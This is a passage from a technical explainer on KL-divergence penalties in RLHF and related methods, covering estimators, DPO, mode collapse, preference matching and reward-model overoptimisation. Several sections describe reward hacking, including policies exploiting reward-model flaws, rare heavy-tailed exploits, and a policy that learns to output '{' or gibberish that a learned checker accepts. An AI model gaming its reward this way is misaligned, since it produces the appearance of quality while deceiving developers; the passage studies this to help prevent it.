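$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

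If the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2. A β of 0.05 then becomes $0.05\times1.02=0.051$. If the policy is at 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls to 0.0495. No step changes β by more than 2 per cent, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. The team's style runs had about 1,950 batches, enough for such slow corrections.

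An adjustable weight makes runs easier to compare because they end at similar distances from the reference model. However, when the policy is closer to the reference model than the chosen distance, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy drifts further, even if the extra reward is tiny or comes from a flaw in the reward model. A fixed β avoids this drawback because it keeps the amount of extra reward needed to offset a given increase in the KL penalty the same throughout training.

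### Estimating the divergence

Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. The three common estimators are usually called K1, K2 and K3. The table applies them to the earlier two-response example, in which the policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.368 nats.

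| Estimator | Value for one sample | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| K2 | $\tfrac12\,[\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]^2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| K3 | $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1+\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

K1 and K3 are correct on average, while K2 is not. K1 is noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it can give a negative estimate, although the KL divergence itself is never negative. K3 is never negative and varies much less than K1 when the two models are close. If the policy gave A a probability of 0.6, the standard deviation of a single estimate would be 0.199 for K1 and 0.005 for K3. At a probability of 0.9, the two would be nearly equal, at 0.66 for K1 and 0.67 for K3.

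K3 is also correct only for tokens sampled from the policy itself, as PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* specifies. It can therefore be wrong when developers speed up training by using a slightly older copy of the policy to generate the responses.

### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence can still give a poor training signal. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number attached to each sample, or add it to the loss, which the training program differentiates in order to reduce. GRPO made adding it to the loss popular.

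Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the second approach usually gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the penalty on each response and how often each response appears. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

For K1, what remains averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. In the two-response example, raising A's logit by a small amount raises $\ln\pi(A)$ by 0.1 times that amount and lowers $\ln\pi(B)$ by 0.9 times it. The average is $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$. The true derivative of the divergence is 0.198, which is positive because making A more common moves the policy further from the reference model.

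K3 in the loss gives a derivative of 0.400, which belongs to the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. It still pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but once there is also a reward, it leads to a different target:

$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the four-response example with β at 0.1, the reversed penalty gives the template a probability of 84 per cent, compared with 95 per cent under the standard target. With β at 0.01, the other three answers have a combined probability of 1.7 per cent, compared with almost zero under the standard target. The reversed penalty preserves rare responses better, but a developer who chose β using the standard formula would not get the intended result.

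K2 is a poor estimate of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the correct derivative of 0.198 for a single choice. For whole responses, Tang and Munos show that adding up separate losses for each token gives at best part of the gradient, because the sum ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. If one opening leads to text where the two models' probabilities match and another leads to text where they differ, the token losses don't push the policy toward the first opening.

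In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the main combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with a reward for correct answers. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1. The table shows their results next to the derivative in the two-response example, where the correct value is 0.198.

| Estimator and placement | Derivative in the example | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
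|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable, with lower scores than K1 in the reward |

With K3 in the reward, the gradient is negative, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model. K3 gives the rare response B a penalty of 2.391 and the common response A a penalty of only 0.143. Training therefore makes B rarer, which raises its penalty again. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the bias and variance of this combination, and the example shows one way the bias causes harm. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss corrects the gradient, since −0.202 and 0.400 sum to 0.198.

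At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss on the Qwen model by a relative 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on university physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics. When responses came from older copies of the policy, training was unstable without a penalty, and either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it.

In these experiments, "collapse" means a sharp loss of accuracy, not a measured loss of variety. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, so the more accurate policy was also the narrower one, at least by that measure. This fits the formula for the reversed target, though the team did not find an explanation for the difference in accuracy.

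Tang and Munos found the incorrect forms in widely used open-source training code and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. An older paper may therefore report that a KL penalty made no difference when its code in effect applied none, because it placed K1 in the loss.

### Choosing the reference model

The penalty can preserve only behavior that the reference model already has, so developers normally use the supervised model that training starts from as the reference. The reward model is usually trained on comparisons between that model's outputs, so its scores are most reliable for similar outputs.

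Small choices about sampling also change the reference distribution. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues divided the reference model's logits by a temperature of 0.7 to improve the quality of its text. If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, this changes them to about 46, 31, 17 and 6 per cent. The KL penalty then kept the trained model close to this narrower distribution.

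Training in several rounds raises the question of whether to keep the first reference model or replace it with the latest policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the first one. They point out that replacing it every round resembles ordinary training on unpenalised reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $n$ rounds with the same reward they are proportional to

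$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{n r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model is reset to the current policy after each round, the target after $n$ rounds is the same as for a single round with a penalty one $n$th as strong. In the four-response example, one round with β at 1 gives the template a probability of 16 per cent. Ten such rounds raise it to 95 per cent, although the policy never moves far in any one round. Some training recipes for verifiable rewards reset the reference model so that the policy can keep moving.

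### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the target also works in reverse. If a policy is the target for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to remove the separate reward model. They substituted $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$ for the reward in the usual loss on human comparisons. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $\ln Z$ cancels and leaves

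$$\text{loss}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the policy has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1. With β at 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.3, so the policy predicts a 57 per cent chance that people will choose the preferred response. To predict 88 per cent, it would need a reward gap of 2, which means changing the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{20}$. A small β therefore allows a very large drift, as it does in reinforcement learning.

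The method doesn't require sampling from the model during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or improved on PPO in summarisation and short dialogues, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. It has since become a standard stage in training, and was used for Olmo 3.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO's KL constraint is only implicit and enters through the reference model in the loss. No term measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on the responses it now generates. If one response wins every comparison it appears in, the loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows, whatever the value of β. Only the limits of the data, the network and the length of training then restrain the policy.

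Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model, but they still optimise a proxy reward, encoded in the policy's own probabilities, and can over-optimise it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, the same pattern seen in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

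### Readings that reveal collapse

The training reward rises in both successful and collapsing runs, so the reward curve alone doesn't show which is happening. It is more useful to compare the curve with a score that the policy does not train on, either from a separate reward model or, better, from fresh human comparisons. If the training reward rises while the other score falls, the policy is exploiting flaws in the training reward.

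Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve describes the second score in reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted to the run,

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

This curve peaks where $\ln d=a/b-1$. If $a/b$ is 2.5, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The constants depend on the reward model, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit rule for how they change with the number of comparisons. Developers with a new dataset still have to measure where the peak is.

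KL divergence is useful for detecting drift but is a poor measure of collapse. In runs without a penalty, Gao and colleagues saw it grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a sudden departure from that trend is worth investigating. The level is harder to interpret, because a policy that ends every story with a wedding might be only 7 nats from the reference model, while a useful policy that has changed in many small ways could be further away. Levels also aren't comparable between methods, since choosing the best of several samples reaches the same gold score at a much lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning does.

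Recording the two parts of the divergence separately helps. Korbak and colleagues list falling entropy, more frequent repetition and worse perplexity (how unlikely the text is under a language model) as signs of collapse. The table shows how the readings differ for three kinds of collapse described earlier.

| Reading | One gibberish string | Varied gibberish | Fluent template |
|---|---|---|---|
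| Training reward | High | High | High |
| KL divergence | Very high | Very high | Can be a few nats |
| Entropy for each prompt | Near zero | High | Can stay high |
| Reference model's probability of the text | Very low | Very low | Close to normal |
| Samples for different prompts | Identical | Different, with a recurring phrase | Different wording, with a shared subject or layout |

Only the last row detects all three. A practical check is to fix a set of prompts that training does not use, sample responses to them at regular intervals, and track variety within and across prompts. Counting the phrases that recur across prompts takes little compute and does not require guessing the template in advance. The same counts for the reference model provide a baseline, since some phrases were common before training.

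Someone also has to read the samples. In the sign-flip accident, measurements of language quality would have looked acceptable because the text was fluent and the penalty was working. The labelers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested giving every labeler an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production.

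## What the penalty does not prevent

The penalised target gives some probability to every response that the reference model could write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on reward models that score individual steps of reasoning, concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee is weak. In the four-response example with β at 0.05, the template has a probability of 99.97 per cent, so a user would see one of the other three answers only about once in 3,100 samples. Even an unpenalised language model offers the same guarantee, because its probabilities never reach exactly zero.

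### Small reward gaps

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a policy would look like if training solved the penalised objective perfectly. They count the result as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. They test this with the odds formula given earlier, which comes from dividing one target probability by another:

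$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely. The table shows how many times more common the better one is in the target.

| Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ |
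| 0.5 | 148 | 22,000 | $5\times10^{21}$ | $10^{217}$ |

In a reward model fitted to comparisons, a gap of 0.1 between two responses means that people would choose the higher-scoring one 52.5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the target distribution would almost never produce the other response. An entropy bonus has the same problem, because its target also depends on the exponential of the reward.

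When two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the target keeps the reference model's odds, whatever the value of β. If the reference model writes one good answer nine times as often as another, so does the target. Such ties are typical of correct-or-incorrect rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues treat the imbalance as a failure, since the rarer answer is just as good. However, the policy then favors the more common answer no more than the starting model did, so training has failed to add variety but has not reduced it.

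If the rarer response has the higher reward, one value of β makes the two equally likely:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

For answer 1 and the template, this is $0.5/\ln 4$, or 0.36. The template becomes more common than answer 1 when β falls below that value. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with 100 options. The formula predicted that the preferred option would change at β = 0.132, and it did change between 0.15 and 0.10. But a value of β that balances one pair of responses will usually leave other pairs unbalanced, so tuning β alone can't give every good response a similar share.

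### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL. SuperHF used the other direction, forward KL, which is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Common advice is to switch to forward KL for more variety, on the grounds that minimizing reverse KL concentrates the model on one mode, while minimizing forward KL makes it cover them all.

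This advice comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. A single bell curve can't match a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, and if it can match the distribution exactly, both divergences are zero when it does.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty measures the distance from the reference model, not from the target, so switching its direction changes the target itself. Under forward KL, the ratio of two responses' probabilities becomes

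$$\frac{\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y_1)}{\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\cdot\frac{\lambda-r(y_2)}{\lambda-r(y_1)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds match the reference model's, as under reverse KL. If the rewards differ, $\lambda$ approaches the highest reward as β shrinks, and the top response again takes nearly all the probability, but much more slowly than under reverse KL, as the earlier four-response example showed.

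GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, minimise the forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Minimising it for the standard target would mean imitating samples from that target, which is impractical because nobody can sample from it directly. Methods that train only on high-reward responses roughly approximate this.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues the opposite, that researchers working with verifiable rewards have neglected other divergences as a remedy for lost diversity. The formulas are consistent with both views. A different divergence can preserve far more variety at the same β, but forward KL still doesn't raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to an equally correct one that is more likely under the reference model.

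### Levelling the rewards of good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold $\tau$ above which a response counts as good. From the good responses in each batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, $z$. Every good response then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

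Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. The added term exactly offsets a response's rarity, so that

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every good response, so the target gives them all equal probability. In the four-response example, with β at 0.2 and a threshold of 1.0, the good responses are answer 1, answer 2 and the template, and answer 1 is the anchor. Their rewards become 1.00, 1.06 and 1.28. The target probabilities change from 20 to 31 per cent for answer 1, from 15 to 31 for answer 2, and from 61 to 31 for the template. The remaining response rises from 4 to 6 per cent.

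Sinha and colleagues agree that the penalty only counteracts the tendency to collapse and needs careful tuning. With their inverse probability scaling, the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse and only controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. A practical advantage of MARA is that nobody has to decide which responses count as the same outcome.

MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so the better of two responses above it gains no advantage. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA also weakens the KL penalty for high-scoring responses. If gibberish scored above the threshold, the target distribution would give it the same probability as a good answer. The method is therefore safer with a reliable automatic check than with a reward model that the policy can exploit.

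In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to choose 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of β values and seeds, all but one run with ordinary rewards collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which the model favoured from the start. The target keeps the starting odds when rewards tie, so runs that settled on 2 can't have followed it, and chance in sampling probably contributed too. With MARA, many runs kept a nearly even split.

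The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled 10 answers to each open-ended test prompt. One comparison method was RLOO, which compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
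| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error for the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so the small gain with reverse KL could be noise. The gain with forward KL is more convincing. Diversity of meaning fell under every method, including MARA.

Results in drug design were also mixed. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.85 from 1,098 to 1,235 on the harder of two tasks. On the other task, it found slightly more molecules scoring above 0.80, but a measure of broad structural variety fell from 67 to 59.

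### Minority preferences

Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another. A perfectly accurate reward model would score the first answer only 0.04 higher. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a model trained without a penalty would always give the majority's choice. A penalty may not help much. If the reference model finds the answers equally likely, the target policy gives the majority's choice 69 per cent of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.05, and 98 per cent when it is 0.01.

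Xiao and colleagues want a policy whose probabilities match the preferences in the reward model:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

If people prefer coffee to tea by 70 to 30, such a policy suggests the two drinks in that ratio. The standard target doesn't do this even when β is 1, because it multiplies the preference odds by the reference model's odds. If the reference model suggests coffee 99 times for every suggestion of tea, but 80 per cent of people prefer tea, the target still suggests coffee 96 per cent of the time.

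Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the reference model's odds are so extreme that human preferences barely affect the result. Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't solve the problem, because the reference model's probability remains as a factor in the target.

The team drew two responses to each prompt from reference versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how common extreme odds are. One response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is a major cause of the imbalance. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a response that is ten tokens longer is 1,024 times less likely.

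This comparison probably overstates how far opinions collapse. A longer answer can be worded in many more ways, each with a tiny probability. Whether a minority view survives depends on the total probability of all the responses that express it, not that of any one wording.

To find a penalty that would give the matching policy, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function $R(\pi)$ to the reward. At the best policy, every response must satisfy

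$$r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)+\mu=0$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that accounts for the probabilities summing to 1. In the matching policy, $r$ equals $\ln\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\ln\pi+\text{constant}$$

and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\ln\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they don't affect which one is best. The average of $-\ln\pi$ is the entropy. Matching preferences therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model.

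Dropping the reference model brings back the gibberish seen in the 2019 entropy-bonus run. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344 with the entropy term alone, compared with about 7 with a KL penalty. The method therefore applies the entropy term only to text that is sufficiently likely under the reference model, and the KL penalty to everything else. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with β at 1 and a likelihood threshold of 0.3.

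| Measure | KL penalty | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average length | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The policy's preferences came 29 per cent closer to the reward model's, and 41 per cent closer on OPT-1.3B. But the responses more than doubled in length and the measured entropy fell. A policy can rank pairs of responses more like the reward model does without producing more varied text.

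Xiao and colleagues intend preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Even for those prompts, its value depends on why preferences split 51–49 between two answers. The split could reflect two groups with firm and opposite tastes, or a population that hardly cares either way, and the comparisons alone may not distinguish the two. Showing both answers matters more in the first case.

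### A preference for familiar text

Preference matching takes labelers' choices at face value, but those choices may already favour conventional writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like familiar text more and find it easier to believe when it is easy to process. They model the reward as the response's true value plus a share of its log probability under the reference model:

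$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the reference model's probabilities to a power above 1, which makes common responses more common. Suppose three jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2 and the shares become about 66, 24 and 11 per cent. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, they become about 92, 7 and 1 per cent. Labelers' preference for familiar text therefore shifts the model toward the most common of several equally good responses, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger.

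To test for this bias, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The team estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

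This is good evidence that people favour probable text, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the estimate could reflect a reasonable preference for helpful answers.

The effect on the target may also be smaller than these estimates suggest, because they use log probability per token while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token corresponds to roughly 0.003 for the whole response. With β at 0.05, the power would be 1.06, and β would have to fall to about 0.003 for the power to reach 2. Typicality bias could therefore have a large effect when the penalty is light but very little effect otherwise.

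The remedy that *Verbalized Sampling* proposes is a change of prompt, with no further training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is the stock joke, but the most likely reply to a request for five is a list of different ones. In the human evaluation, 30 annotators for each task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

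| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of responses | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| A list with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. Measured with embeddings, the diversity of creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high with this method as with direct prompting. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 gained more than smaller ones.

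*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers. It measured the share of possible answers that a model listed for simple questions. After 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent for GPT-4o. The exact prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* did worse than asking for all the answers with both models, covering 89.3 per cent with Llama and 77.6 per cent with GPT-4o. These questions have answers that a program can count, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for poems and stories.

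Asking for either kind of list doesn't change the policy, so someone who asks for one joke will still usually get the stock one. But if a different request produces other good jokes, the policy has kept much of the variety that the usual prompt doesn't elicit.

### How quality changes with distance

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but not whether it moves in a useful direction. Gao and colleagues measured the effect on quality with proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using the scores of a larger "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a program draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The reinforcement learning scores followed the curve given earlier, $d\,(a-b\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The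 best-of-$n$ scores followed a similar curve with different constants:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. Choosing the best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

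For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, so the team could describe the effect of size through $b$ alone. If a better reward model raises $a/b$ from 2.5 to 3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 55, so no single KL limit is right for every reward model. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

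The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty behaved like early stopping. They set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the drift, and it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why.

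"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either the reward used to train it or the separate reward used to evaluate it, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A KL limit can therefore rule out harmless changes and still allow harmful ones.

Random error in the reward model would not by itself make quality fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy is real:

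$$\text{real share}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise in the reward has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of each gain in reward is a real gain in quality, so quality keeps rising. Since the gold scores eventually fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must be of a different kind.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

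In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a kind of error in the reward that can make a KL penalty fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. They write the reward as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, and whether the penalty can fail in this way depends on how often the reference model's responses have extremely large errors.

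How much the KL penalty prevents depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, the tail is heavy if this probability falls as $t^{-2}$ and light if it falls as $e^{-t}$. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward level and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within that divergence.

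The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally writes a response with an error above a threshold $t$. If it does so with probability $c/t$, these responses add at least about $c$ to the average reward, because each one contributes $t$ or more. The increase in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The table shows this for $c=10$.

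| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 nats | 10.0 nats |

In all four cases, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. With the heavy tail and the higher threshold, the policy gives its usual answer 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its average quality barely changes despite the gain in reward. No choice of β prevents this, because the constant $Z$ in the target formula is infinite and training has no proper target to approach.

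If the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to policies of ever higher quality. Heavy-tailed errors don't guarantee failure, because the policies in the proof are only one way of earning a high reward. Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely when developers adjust β to maintain a chosen KL divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their style tasks. With the divergence fixed, a policy can keep raising its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, sacrificing ordinary quality.

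The reward models the team tested appeared to be light-tailed. They plotted the scores that two openly available models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution. Only Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, and those sequences are far from anything a chat model would write.

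Sampling can miss rare exploits, so the team also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best sequence in 1 per cent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. In the proof, by contrast, a huge gain in reward requires almost no divergence.

These tests cover only two fairly small reward models, and failing to find an exploit that incurs little KL penalty doesn't prove that none exists. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this does not make the errors independent of quality. The judges that Liu and colleagues used could not give a score above 9, and policies still exploited them, including in runs with a KL penalty.

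## Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

A verifiable reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, needs no reward model. Since early 2025, many developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have trained on such rewards with β set to zero. This combination of a fixed reward and no KL penalty produced gibberish and stock phrases in the earlier experiments, but these developers had reasons to expect better results.

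### Why developers dropped it

*DAPO* (2025), an openly released training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in removing it, and the Olmo 3 developers also left it out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the KL penalty (β = 0) in Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that corrects biases in how it averages rewards and losses. They argued that a reward model is accurate only near its training data, whereas a rule for checking answers works equally well on any text. Without the penalty, the training program also doesn't have to store the reference model or run it on every response. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter reference model take up 64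 gigabytes.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained policies with different checkers and regularly compared the rewards with GPT-4o's judgments of the same responses. When the checker was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task, the rewards stopped matching GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 training iterations. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable.

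Rules can also accept wrong answers, for example when a response reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. A KL penalty would not correct this because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, the penalty does not depend on which accepted answers are correct.

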